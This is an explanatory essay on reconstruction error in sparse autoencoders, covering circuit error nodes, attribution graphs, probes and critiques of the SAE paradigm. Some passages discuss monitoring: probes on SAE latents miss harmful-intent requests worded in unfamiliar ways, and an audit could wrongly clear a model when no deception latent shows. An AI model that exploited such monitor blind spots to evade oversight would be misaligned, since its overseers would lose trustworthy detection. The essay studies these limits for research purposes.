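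Their most direct test measures how well the model performs when its activations are reconstructed from explanations of the latents. They described each latent by the short text patterns that activate it, used those descriptions to predict how strongly it would activate on new text, decoded the predictions and inserted the result into the model. A latent that fires on a single activation has no pattern to describe, so the infinitely wide dictionary would score badly. GPT-2 small kept more of its performance in this test than it would with an explanation that covered only which token tends to follow which. The descriptions can capture only simple patterns, so the score is probably an underestimate.

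Wider dictionaries did better on this test, as did dictionaries with fewer active latents, even though activating fewer latents increases the reconstruction error.

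## How do circuit studies and probes handle the part left out?

None of the repairs removes the reconstruction error, so anyone who uses an SAE to explain a model's behaviour must decide what to do with it. Dropping it damages the model, so the explanation would describe the damaged version. Researchers who study circuits, the groups of internal parts that together produce a behaviour, usually compute the error on the original input, add it back, and hold it fixed while they change the latents. The model then gives its normal output, but part of what produces it remains unexplained. Tests from 2026 suggest that holding the error fixed can also make predictions about the model worse. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, leave the error out when they read only an SAE's latents, and this can reveal whether the error contained something useful.

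### An equation that is always true

With the error added back, an activation is

$$x = \hat{x} + e = b_{pre} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i + e$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of latent *i* and *d*<sub>i</sub> is its direction. Since *e* is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal, the equation holds for every SAE, including one with random directions. A model that runs on the right-hand side gives its usual output however bad the dictionary is, so the match is no evidence for the latents.

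If researchers switch off latent *j* and keep everything else, including the error *e*, the activation becomes *x* − *z*<sub>j</sub>*d*<sub>j</sub>, the original minus one pattern. The rest of the dictionary doesn't affect the result. This is a cleaner experiment than switching off a latent in a spliced model, where the damage from splicing would mix with the latent's effect. It can show that the output depends on that pattern, but not how much of the computation the latents cover, because *e* supplies whatever they lack.

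With SAEs at several layers, holding the error fixed becomes an approximation. Switching off an early latent changes the activation at a later layer from *x* to *x*′, which has its own reconstruction *x̂*′ and error *e*′. The model should receive *x̂*′ + *e*′, but with the original error *e* held fixed, it receives *x̂*′ + *e*. The method is therefore accurate only if the difference between the two errors has little effect on the result.

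### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) includes the error explicitly in its circuits. The paper trains SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The paper represents the model as a network whose nodes are the individual latents and the errors, with a separate set of nodes for each token.

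"Sparse Feature Circuits" finds the nodes that matter for a task by comparing pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are", so the paper measures the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's importance is how much this difference changes when the node is given its value from the other input. Running the model once per node would take too long, so the paper estimates the changes from the model's gradients and keeps the nodes with the largest effects.

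An error node gets one importance score, as a latent does. But a latent is a single direction with a strength, while an error in this model is a vector of 512 numbers, so a high score shows that something in the vector matters to the task but not what. Marks and colleagues therefore thought it unfair to compare circuits containing error nodes with circuits made of neurons, and they also tested their circuits with the error nodes removed.

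*Sparse Feature Circuits* scores a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing the attention and feed-forward errors did less harm, as in the splicing experiments.

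They also ran the reverse test, switching off the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. Removing a few latents eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error left in place. So the errors were not enough for the task on their own, although the model could not do it well without them. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality.

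### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used error nodes on a much larger scale. Instead of SAEs they used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt they replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's predictions, added the errors back, and froze the attention patterns at their original values. This reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly. They then traced how strongly each node influences the others and drew the results as a diagram they called an attribution graph.

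An error node in these graphs has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If information passes from a word in the prompt to a latent, then through a part of the computation that the transcoder misses, and on to the answer, the missed part appears as an error node. A reader can see how strongly it affected the answer but can't trace that effect back to the prompt.

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. Both use absolute influences, scaled so that those on each node add up to one. The completeness score is the share of these influences that comes from latents or input tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to input tokens rather than to errors.

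Suppose a graph has one chain, from a token to latent A, then to latent B, then to the output. At each step, 90% of the influence comes from the previous node and 10% from an error. The completeness score is 90%, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or 73%. With ten such steps, the completeness score would still be 90% but the replacement score would be 35%, so a small error at each step can leave most of a long computation unexplained.

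Adding the errors back also hides how poorly the transcoder does without them. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder and no error correction, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of prompts. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

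Researchers tested many of the graphs by changing groups of latents in the original model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. These tests are better evidence than the exact match on the original prompt, because a random dictionary would fail them, but they provide little evidence about whatever passed through the error nodes.

### Do latent circuits describe a task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit found on some examples of a task describes the task in general. They mostly studied circuits made of neurons or of larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks), but they repeated the study with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. At each of the 26 layers, they used the SAE with about 16,000 latents whose L0 was closest to 100. On their prompts, these SAEs left from 6% of the variance unexplained at the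 first layer to 53% at layer 22. They computed the errors on the original input and left them in place throughout.

The six tasks included addition, science questions, and indirect object identification, in which the model must choose the right name to complete a sentence. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the latents by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of latents that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then measured how much of a typical example's list the circuit covered (its consistency) and how much more removing the circuit reduced accuracy on its task than removing another task's circuit did (its specificity). The table gives this specificity gap as a percentage of the model's original accuracy.

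| Circuit made of | Share of an example's list covered | Specificity gap | Average size of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% | −0.2% | – |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Latent circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size, but not much more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where latents that recur across examples made up 41% of a typical list, compared with 4% for neurons. SAEs with 65,000 latents did not improve consistency on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

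This is disappointing if latents are the units in which the model computes, because we would then expect it to use many of the same latents whenever it does the same task. However, the top 10% of latents probably includes many that represent the content of a particular example, such as the names in a sentence. Part of what the examples have in common could also be in the errors, which were not candidates for the circuit. Li and Subramani didn't test this, but it is possible because half of the variance at layer 22 is unexplained.

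The fixed errors can also make a circuit look less important than it is when the researchers switch latents off. At each of the 26 layers, the model receives an error computed before the change, which can restore information that the change was meant to remove. On the name task, switching off the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, possibly because the errors were enough to preserve the answer. But switching off each example's own top 10% of latents lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, so the probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. The errors evidently could not preserve the answer alone. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that pick out the name differ between examples.

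### The error moves when the latents do

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested the effect of holding the error fixed after an intervention, using TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. In a TopK SAE, a latent whose score is below a cutoff has a strength of zero. If an intervention at one layer pushes a latent's score at the next layer from just below the cutoff to just above it, that latent's strength jumps from zero to about the size of the cutoff, and the latent it replaces drops to zero.

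A small change in an activation can cause a large change in the SAE's error. Suppose the activation is (1.00, 0.99) and the SAE has one latent along each axis, only one of which can be active at a time. The reconstruction is (1.00, 0) and the error is (0, 0.99). If an intervention earlier in the model changes the activation to (0.99, 1.00), the second latent activates instead of the first, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 1.00) and the error becomes (0.99, 0).

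The activation moved by 0.014, but the reconstruction moved by 1.41, a hundred times as far. The change in the error cancels nearly all of that movement. If we keep the old error, the model receives (0, 1.00) + (0, 0.99) = (0, 1.99), which is far from the true activation even though the latents are exactly right.

Li found the same effect in real SAEs. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in latent strengths. The sum of their contributions was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the change in the activation. The reconstruction error also changed and cancelled the excess.

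An ordinary attribution graph predicts the effect of an intervention from gradients and assumes that the same latents stay active. Li's margin graph instead uses the predicted scores to identify which latents will switch on or off. On a pair of SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted latent changes from 74% of the true change to 12%. This should also improve predictions of the model's output.

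They gave worse predictions. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement by inserting each graph's predicted latents at layer 4 while keeping the old reconstruction error. Li then compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the change the intervention actually caused. The table covers 4,893 interventions that had an appreciable effect. Mean errors are in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

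| Latents inserted, with the old reconstruction error | Mean error in the predicted change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Exactly correct latents | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

With the error frozen, even exactly correct latents gave worse predictions than assuming that the intervention had no effect. When Li inserted the exact latents together with the *new* error to check the code, the prediction was right to within rounding, as it has to be. So the loss came entirely from freezing the error. The ordinary graph did better because it ignores both the jumps in the latents and the change in the error that would have cancelled them.

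The problem was worse over two layers. Li predicted the latents at a third layer by passing only the change in the middle layer's latents through the next part of the model. Even with the correct middle latents, the median prediction error was 99.6% of the true change, barely better than predicting no change. When Li instead passed the correct change in the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, the median prediction error fell to 2.9%. Anyone tracing a path from latent to latent across layers has the same problem unless they also track how the reconstruction error changes.

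The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs for a very small model, with only 16 latents active per token. If more were active, each jump would be a smaller part of the whole. Li also tested one pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents grow smoothly from zero instead of jumping. In the median case, the change in these latents accounted for 38% of the activation's movement and the error for the other 62%, so holding the error fixed would discard more than half of the intervention's effect on that layer. Li did not test Anthropic's transcoders, which work differently from both kinds of SAE.

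### Probes that leave the error out

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If *w* is the list of weights, the probe's score divides neatly in two:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

If a probe trained on the full activation does better than one trained on the SAE's reconstruction, the error probably contains information relevant to the probe's task, which someone who looks only at the reconstruction would miss.

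Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this comparison in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025). They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Including such requests makes this a realistic test of monitoring, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards look for wordings its developers didn't anticipate.

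Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on around 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. This could have been because they used so few latents, but a probe trained on the whole reconstruction also did significantly worse than the raw-activation probe on unfamiliar requests. Smith and colleagues took this to mean that the SAE had discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

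When the team trained SAEs on chat data, the gap to the raw-activation probes shrank by about half. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on ordinary text lack features for refusal. These results contributed to the team's decision to put less work into SAEs.

Other comparisons have also mostly favoured raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve results. However, Anthropic researchers had reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024) that classifiers built on latents could match or beat those built on raw activations at detecting dangerous questions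 about biology. Which works better may therefore depend on the SAE and on whether its dictionary covers the subject.

A worse probe doesn't prove that the error contains a neat feature for harmful intent, because the SAE may have distorted the relevant latents on unfamiliar requests. The information would then still be in the reconstruction, but not in the form the probe had learned. Either way, a monitor that uses only the latents would miss requests that a simpler one would catch with less compute.

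Marks and colleagues have the best example of the opposite outcome, where the latents were enough. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women. On balanced data, its output matched a person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. A person then looked through the latents the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. After that, the output matched gender 54.0% of the time (50% would mean the classifier ignored it) and profession 88.5% of the time.

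The errors stayed in place, so they could have preserved the gender signal. The researchers also retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the latents still off. It could easily have used a strong gender signal in the errors as a shortcut, but its output matched gender only 52.0% of the time, and its accuracy on profession rose to 93.1%. Gender is a common concept that affects many words in a biography, so an SAE is likely to represent it well. Harmful intent is rarer in training text and takes more forms.

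### Does the practice hide the gap?

Adding the error back can be defended because researchers want to explain the original model, and a model without the error is a different and usually worse one. An error node shows where the explanation stops and how strongly the unexplained part affects the answer. Dropping the error could produce a tidier diagram, but of a less accurate model. Marks and colleagues also removed their error nodes and reported the damage, and Anthropic's scores fall when more of a graph's influence comes from errors.

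The objection to restoring the errors is that the restored model always matches the original, whatever the dictionary, so the match cannot count against the SAE. Low scores could, but nobody has said how low a score would have to be before we should give up the dictionary or the assumption behind it. Marks and colleagues describe the error as components "not yet captured by our SAEs", which assumes that a better SAE would capture them. The error node gives no reason to think so, because it would look the same even if the missing part could not be written as a sparse sum.

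The bookkeeping defence is stronger for a single prompt than for interventions. On one fixed prompt the error is a constant, and a graph can report its influence accurately. Once researchers change a latent and let the effects spread through later layers, the error should change too, and Li's results show that ignoring this can make a correct description of the latents worse than useless for predicting the output. Researchers who have the full model can run it again after the intervention and recompute the error at every layer. But then the prediction comes from the model, not the graph, and the part of the effect that passes through the errors is still unexplained.

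How much the error matters depends on the claim. If switching off a latent changes the output while the error at the same layer is held fixed, that is good evidence that the latent's direction matters to the output, whatever the error contains. A claim that a list of latents is the *whole* mechanism needs a test with the errors removed, and the residual-stream circuits of Marks and colleagues did badly on that test. A monitor built on latents should be compared, as DeepMind did, with a probe that has access to the full activations, including the error.

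## Do researchers treat the error as a puzzle to solve or as a refutation?

Most researchers who write about the reconstruction error treat it as a puzzle, and respond by training better SAEs or switching to a related method. Others accept it as a flaw in a useful tool. Some critics think SAEs rest on a wrong assumption, but they argue mostly from other evidence, and several of their arguments would hold even if the error were zero. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in March 2025 because, it said, SAEs did worse than a simpler method on a practical task.

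### Four explanations from 2024

Researchers saw early on that they had a choice. Anders and Bloom, who spliced SAEs into GPT-2 small in early 2024, began their post with four possible explanations for the SAEs' imperfect scores:

1. The assumptions behind SAEs are mostly right, but researchers are bad at training them.
2. SAEs need more active latents per token than researchers would like.
3. Part of the activation is dense or otherwise hard to learn, so SAEs systematically miss it.
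4. The assumptions behind SAEs are wrong on some level.

They thought the answer should decide whether researchers train SAEs differently, work on particular technical problems, or stop using SAEs.

They proposed checking whether the errors are random or depend on things like the task, the layer and the training settings. But this test can't separate bad training from wrong assumptions, because both produce systematic errors. The clearest pattern they found was that SAEs did badly on texts longer than those in their training data. They recommended training on longer texts, which is what someone who blamed bad training would do.

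Anders and Bloom expected that allowing more active latents would make SAEs less interpretable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that allowing too few also does harm, because the SAE then mixes correlated features together. Suppose feature A is active on every token and feature B on half of them, and both have strength 1 and point at right angles. An SAE has two latents but may activate only one per token. If its latents are A and B, its average squared error is 0.5, because it misses B whenever B is present. If its latents are A and the mixture A + B, its error is zero. If it could activate two latents per token, A and B would also give zero error.

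So when too few latents are active, the SAE with the smaller error can be the one with the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0, as if no value of L0 were more correct than another. Their result also makes the second explanation less discouraging, because raising L0 could, up to a point, improve both the error and the latents.

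### Better SAEs

Gao and colleagues suggested that their error floor might come from unstructured noise in GPT-4's activations, or from some other kind of structure there. If it is noise, the SAE hasn't failed, because a method for finding patterns should leave noise out. But by their formula, the floor makes up most of the error in an SAE as wide as their largest, and splicing their largest SAE into GPT-4 did considerable damage. Losing noise shouldn't hurt later layers that much. So the floor can be noise only if the damage came mainly from the rest of the error or from the SAE's unfinished training.

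Their larger SAEs also generally did better on measures other than the error, which gives researchers a reason to continue even if part of the error never goes away.

Engels and colleagues were more worried about what the floor meant for the "ambitious" agenda, which aims to break a whole network down into variables and the programs that use them. They warned that SAEs might never learn some of the nonlinear error. Still, they saw "room to make SAEs better, not just bigger", and suggested dense side channels, penalties other than sparsity and new ways of learning dictionaries. These suggestions treat the error as a puzzle, but replacing sparsity would give up the assumption that defines an SAE. Researchers could then call the result either a better SAE or a rival to it.

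Anthropic has continued with the approach. Templeton and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that, after the company's success with a one-layer model, a major concern had been whether the method would scale to state-of-the-art models. They tested this by training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's 2025 circuit studies moved to cross-layer transcoders, which still rely on sparse sums of directions. The company evidently thought the approach worth pursuing, but that doesn't establish whether the part SAEs fail to reconstruct can be written as a sparse sum.

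### Does a model need a direction for everything it knows?

The best-known criticism of the central assumption came from Lewis Smith, a member of DeepMind's team who was speaking only for himself. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates the weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis from a third claim, that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. Smith considered the weak version well supported. If the strong version and the third claim were both true, a long enough list of latents would completely describe a model. He thought many research plans relied on this, including a proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe.

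His main objection uses an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might contain an explicit picture of the board, but it must also use that picture. If using one explicit representation always required another to interpret it, the chain would never end, so at some point the program must simply behave in the right way. A network could therefore follow the rule for how knights move without having a direction for that rule.

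This objection weakens Olah's estimate of the missing features, which he based on Claude's knowledge of coffee shops and street crossings. Smith replied that the inference works only if the model needs a direction for everything it knows. If some knowledge exists only in how the weights process a question, an SAE with zero reconstruction error could still lack a latent for it. A defender of the estimate can answer that when Claude names a street, that information must pass through the activations in some form. But the form could differ from question to question.

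Smith also mentioned a test in the discussion below his essay. If a model had a fixed set of true features, a sufficiently wide and well-tuned SAE should settle on them, and the scaling curve might change suddenly when it does. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Gao and colleagues' curve for GPT-4 is smooth too, but that is weak evidence against a fixed set of true features, because GPT-4 may have far more features than any SAE has had latents.

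In the same discussion, Smith predicted that defenders might respond to counterexamples such as circular features by adding "epicycles", or by making the definition of a feature vaguer, which he called a common move. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong in the title, and that the regress argument had probably always been fatal to the version in which every direction has a human meaning. He also thought that "SAE realism", the belief that SAEs find a model's true variables, had become much less common.

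### Features of the activations or of the model?

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, challenged a different assumption in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025). They argued that analysing one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find "features of the activations" instead of the features that the model's computation uses. Patterns in the text a model reads can show up in its activations even if no later layer uses them.

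They also argued that we can't learn from sparsity how the model divides things up. Suppose activations combine colours and shapes, with *k* colours and *k* shapes present at a time. A dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes needs 2*k* active latents, while a dictionary of combinations such as "blue square" needs *k*². When *k* is 1, as in Leask and colleagues' example, the combinations are sparser, with 1 active latent instead of 2. When *k* is 3, the separate entries are sparser, with 6 instead of 9. Which dictionary is sparser depends on *k*, not on whether the later layers read separate or combined features.

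This criticism would apply even if SAEs had no reconstruction error. When a reader suggested that SAEs could still find the right features in a different arrangement, they replied that the same is true of individual neurons. Neurons represent every activation perfectly, and the model's features are all combinations of them, but that doesn't make neurons a good explanation. They argued that if researchers need information about the model's computation to convert one set of units into another, the SAE hasn't done its whole job, which was to find the right units.

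The reader's answer shows that the error should matter most to people who want to know which concepts a model represents. The reader wrote that knowing this would already be amazing, even without knowing exactly how the model arranges the concepts, and that the biggest problem with SAEs was that they don't capture all of them. People with this goal can tolerate a wrong arrangement but not a large unexplained remainder. Chughtai and Bushnaq have almost the opposite priorities, since they would object even to an SAE that left nothing out.

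Other readers thought that experiments could solve part of the problem, because if changing a latent changes the model's output as expected, the model must be using something close to that latent. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said this was why the title included "may be". They replied that such experiments can show that a latent affects the output, but can't easily distinguish the model's real feature from something similar. They preferred methods that use more of the model's structure, such as transcoders and SAEs trained on the model's output, but doubted that these were enough in their current form.

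### Different dictionaries with the same error

Even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity wouldn't identify a single correct dictionary. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any point in a plane, with at most two active at once. The same four latents rotated by 30 degrees can also rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active. If the data fill the plane evenly, both sets have the same error and the same L0. More structured data can narrow the choice, but researchers don't know whether real activations have enough structure to settle it.

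Critics therefore have two separate objections. An SAE isn't faithful, because its reconstruction leaves something out, and its latents may not be unique, because another dictionary could do equally well. Requiring more sparsity makes the reconstruction less faithful, and allowing less sparsity doesn't guarantee that the latents are unique.

The uniqueness problem appears in practice. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points against a baseline of random dictionaries. With a small training budget, the error could appear to have settled while the similarity between the trained dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the baseline. A researcher looking only at the error would have stopped training too early. Longer training brought the directions closer together, so some of the disagreement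 came from too little training. But agreement on when latents are active and what they do lagged behind.

Another 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tests whether SAEs beat random baselines. With an L0 of 160, the baselines were competitive with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on four evaluation metrics. (BatchTopK limits active latents across a batch of tokens instead of on each one.) This result weakens the case for treating a high score as proof that an SAE has found real features. It could also mean that the metrics are too easy, in which case they would be of little use for judging any SAE, good or bad.

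These results suggest that an SAE whose error has levelled off hasn't necessarily found the model's units. Researchers may be training SAEs badly, or a model may have no single set of units to find. Agreement between dictionaries from longer runs would favour the first explanation. If dictionaries kept disagreeing however long researchers trained them, the second would become more plausible, unless each SAE was learning a different part of a very large set of units.

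### A field in crisis?

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argued that such problems had become a crisis in the sense of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In Kuhn's account, scientists ordinarily solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, but begin to question it when unsolved anomalies pile up. Sharkey is the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and helped introduce SAEs to the field.

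He thinks that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience, and has gone through two smaller ones, which he calls waves. The first looked for meaning in individual neurons and ran into trouble with polysemantic neurons. The second began around 2022 with superposition and then sparse dictionary learning. Sharkey believes that it entered a crisis in 2025, and he lists these anomalies:

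- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- It is unclear how to identify multidimensional features or tell where one stops.
- The theory doesn't explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the features in larger ones aren't basic units.
- Features split into narrower ones, or one latent takes over cases that belong to another.
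- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads.
- SAEs have had mixed results on practical tasks.

Reconstruction error isn't on Sharkey's list. The closest item is that small dictionaries miss features, which is only one possible source of the error. Sharkey certainly knew about the problem, since *Open Problems* discusses it. He mentions shrinkage, but as an earlier anomaly that prompted a flurry of solutions. So even a researcher who thinks the paradigm is in crisis doesn't treat reconstruction error as a main reason for thinking so.

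Some readers questioned Sharkey's diagnosis in replies to his post. One thought the comparison with neuroscience was loose, because nearly every science manipulates one thing to see its effect on another. Another thought the failure of SAE latents was unsurprising and that the community had ignored similar warnings from the wider field of explainable AI. Sharkey accepted that the choice of parent field is subjective, and doubted that it should much change what researchers do. He had also noted in the post that some researchers don't feel a crisis, and that work within the second wave continued to make progress.

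#### A method with no remainder

As an alternative, Sharkey proposes parameter decomposition, which splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. Researchers look for components that add up exactly to the original weights, are each as simple as possible, and are needed in as small a number as possible on any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without affecting the output on text that doesn't use that fact. Sharkey calls these components mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one.

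He argues that no mechanism can be missing, because the components have to add up to the whole network. At worst, some components will be larger or more complicated than necessary. He also expects this requirement to prevent features from splitting endlessly, because a fixed set of weights can only be divided so far, whereas researchers can always add more latents to an SAE.

A reader objected that researchers might extract the components they can explain and be left with a large one they can't. This seems right, because the parts can add up exactly without being meaningful, as with error nodes. A leftover component would at least be the same on every token, though, like the matrix in a skip transcoder. A second reader worried that different mechanisms might each need the full strength of the same weights. In the worst case, the only valid decomposition might be a single component containing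 the entire model.

Sharkey wrote that the method resolved the anomalies "in theory", but that current versions were not scalable or robust enough to show this in practice, and that it was not yet a third wave. The argument for it in his post is conceptual. To count as a successful rival, the method would have to explain a language model's behaviour at least as well as SAEs do, with components that people can understand, and Sharkey offered no such result. SAE researchers are therefore not ignoring a proven alternative.

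### What DeepMind's decision was about

Sharkey saw DeepMind's negative results as the tipping point after earlier problems with SAEs. Smith and colleagues had found that linear probes detected harmful intent better than SAEs did, and noted that probes take little compute and perform very well. Because of this and parallel work, they wrote, they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They were deciding where to spend effort, not claiming that the theory behind SAEs is false.

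The reconstruction error played a part, since the team inferred that the SAE had thrown away relevant information. But the team had already released Gemma Scope, whose reconstructions were visibly imperfect, and continued to work on SAEs. It would have had no reason to cut back if SAE probes had beaten ordinary ones despite the error, and much the same reason to cut back if SAEs had reconstructed the activations perfectly and still been no better than ordinary probes.

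Kantamneni and colleagues, some of them from the DeepMind team, also put practical results first. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that reconstruction loss, which newer SAE designs had improved, may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks researchers care about. They said they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. They concluded that there was not yet much evidence that SAEs were useful in their current form, and said that progress should come through practical applications.

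A poor reconstruction is evidence about SAEs and the theory behind them, at least for people who had expected a good one, while a poor result on a task is evidence about whether to use SAEs. SAEs can do worse than a simple probe even if the theory is correct, because a probe trained on labelled examples only has to find the one direction that separates those examples. SAEs can also be useful even if the theory is wrong. DeepMind's decision is therefore weaker evidence about the linear representation hypothesis than its effect on the field might suggest.

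The laboratories' next steps were also mixed. DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. That December, Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, and his colleagues argued that researchers should move away from completely reverse-engineering large models and towards more pragmatic methods that help with concrete safety problems. Anthropic had moved to transcoders by then, and Qwen Scope came out in 2026. The field seems to have lowered its expectations of SAEs while continuing to use them, rather than declaring them refuted.

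### Using SAEs to look for the unknown

SAEs might have an advantage in tasks where nobody knows what to look for. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept that someone already has in mind. An SAE finds candidate concepts without labelled examples, and some may surprise the researcher, like the curve for measurement error that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. The reconstruction error does limited harm here, because even if the SAE misses some concepts, researchers can use other means, including a probe, to test the ones it finds.

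Smith came close to this view in his later review. He wrote that people still found SAEs valuable for exploration and debugging, and that they were useful as an approximation "rather than a search for the 'ground truth' variables of the model". He left open whether they were worth the resources needed to develop them. Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

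SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on some discovery tasks, such as spotting misleading correlations and finding poor-quality data. SAEs seemed promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results. The researchers said they couldn't rule out that SAEs would be useful for other tasks. The case for discovery is therefore plausible, but it depends on examples in which an SAE finds something important that simpler methods miss.

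### Can an instrument be refuted?

Someone who uses SAEs this way could say that it is a mistake to ask whether the error refutes them, because an SAE is an instrument and instruments aren't true or false. When a telescope shows some stars as a blur, astronomers learn how blurry it is, use it for the things it can resolve, and build a better one if they can. On this view, the FVU is a specification of the SAE, like a telescope's resolution.

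The objection is right about the SAE itself, which is only a set of weights trained to lower a loss. It would also be right about researchers who use latents only as hints. Smith made a similar point in his original essay. He noted that his own job was working on SAEs, and said they can be a useful direction of research even if the strong hypothesis is false.

But researchers often claim more than that. Someone who says that a model "used its deception feature" implies that the model has such a unit and that it affected the answer. An auditor who clears a model because no suspicious latent is active also assumes that deception would show up among the latents. These are claims about the language model, and they can be false. Olah makes a similar assumption in his telescope comparison, which treats the features as stars that existed before anyone looked.

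The reconstruction error does little to weaken the claim that a particular latent matters, which researchers can test by changing that latent. It does weaken the claim that an absent latent means an absent concept, because the concept could be in the error. It counts most directly against the claim that the latents are a complete list of what the model represents, which the plan to check every feature for safety requires. A researcher can avoid making all three claims by calling the SAE an instrument, but must then give up the conclusions that depend on them.

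Retreating to the instrument view also changes what SAEs have to do to succeed. A theory of how networks represent things can be interesting even if it has no immediate use, but an instrument has to be better than the alternatives at something, by enough to justify the resources it takes. Someone who takes this view can ignore an FVU of 20% but not a linear probe that does the same job better with less compute.
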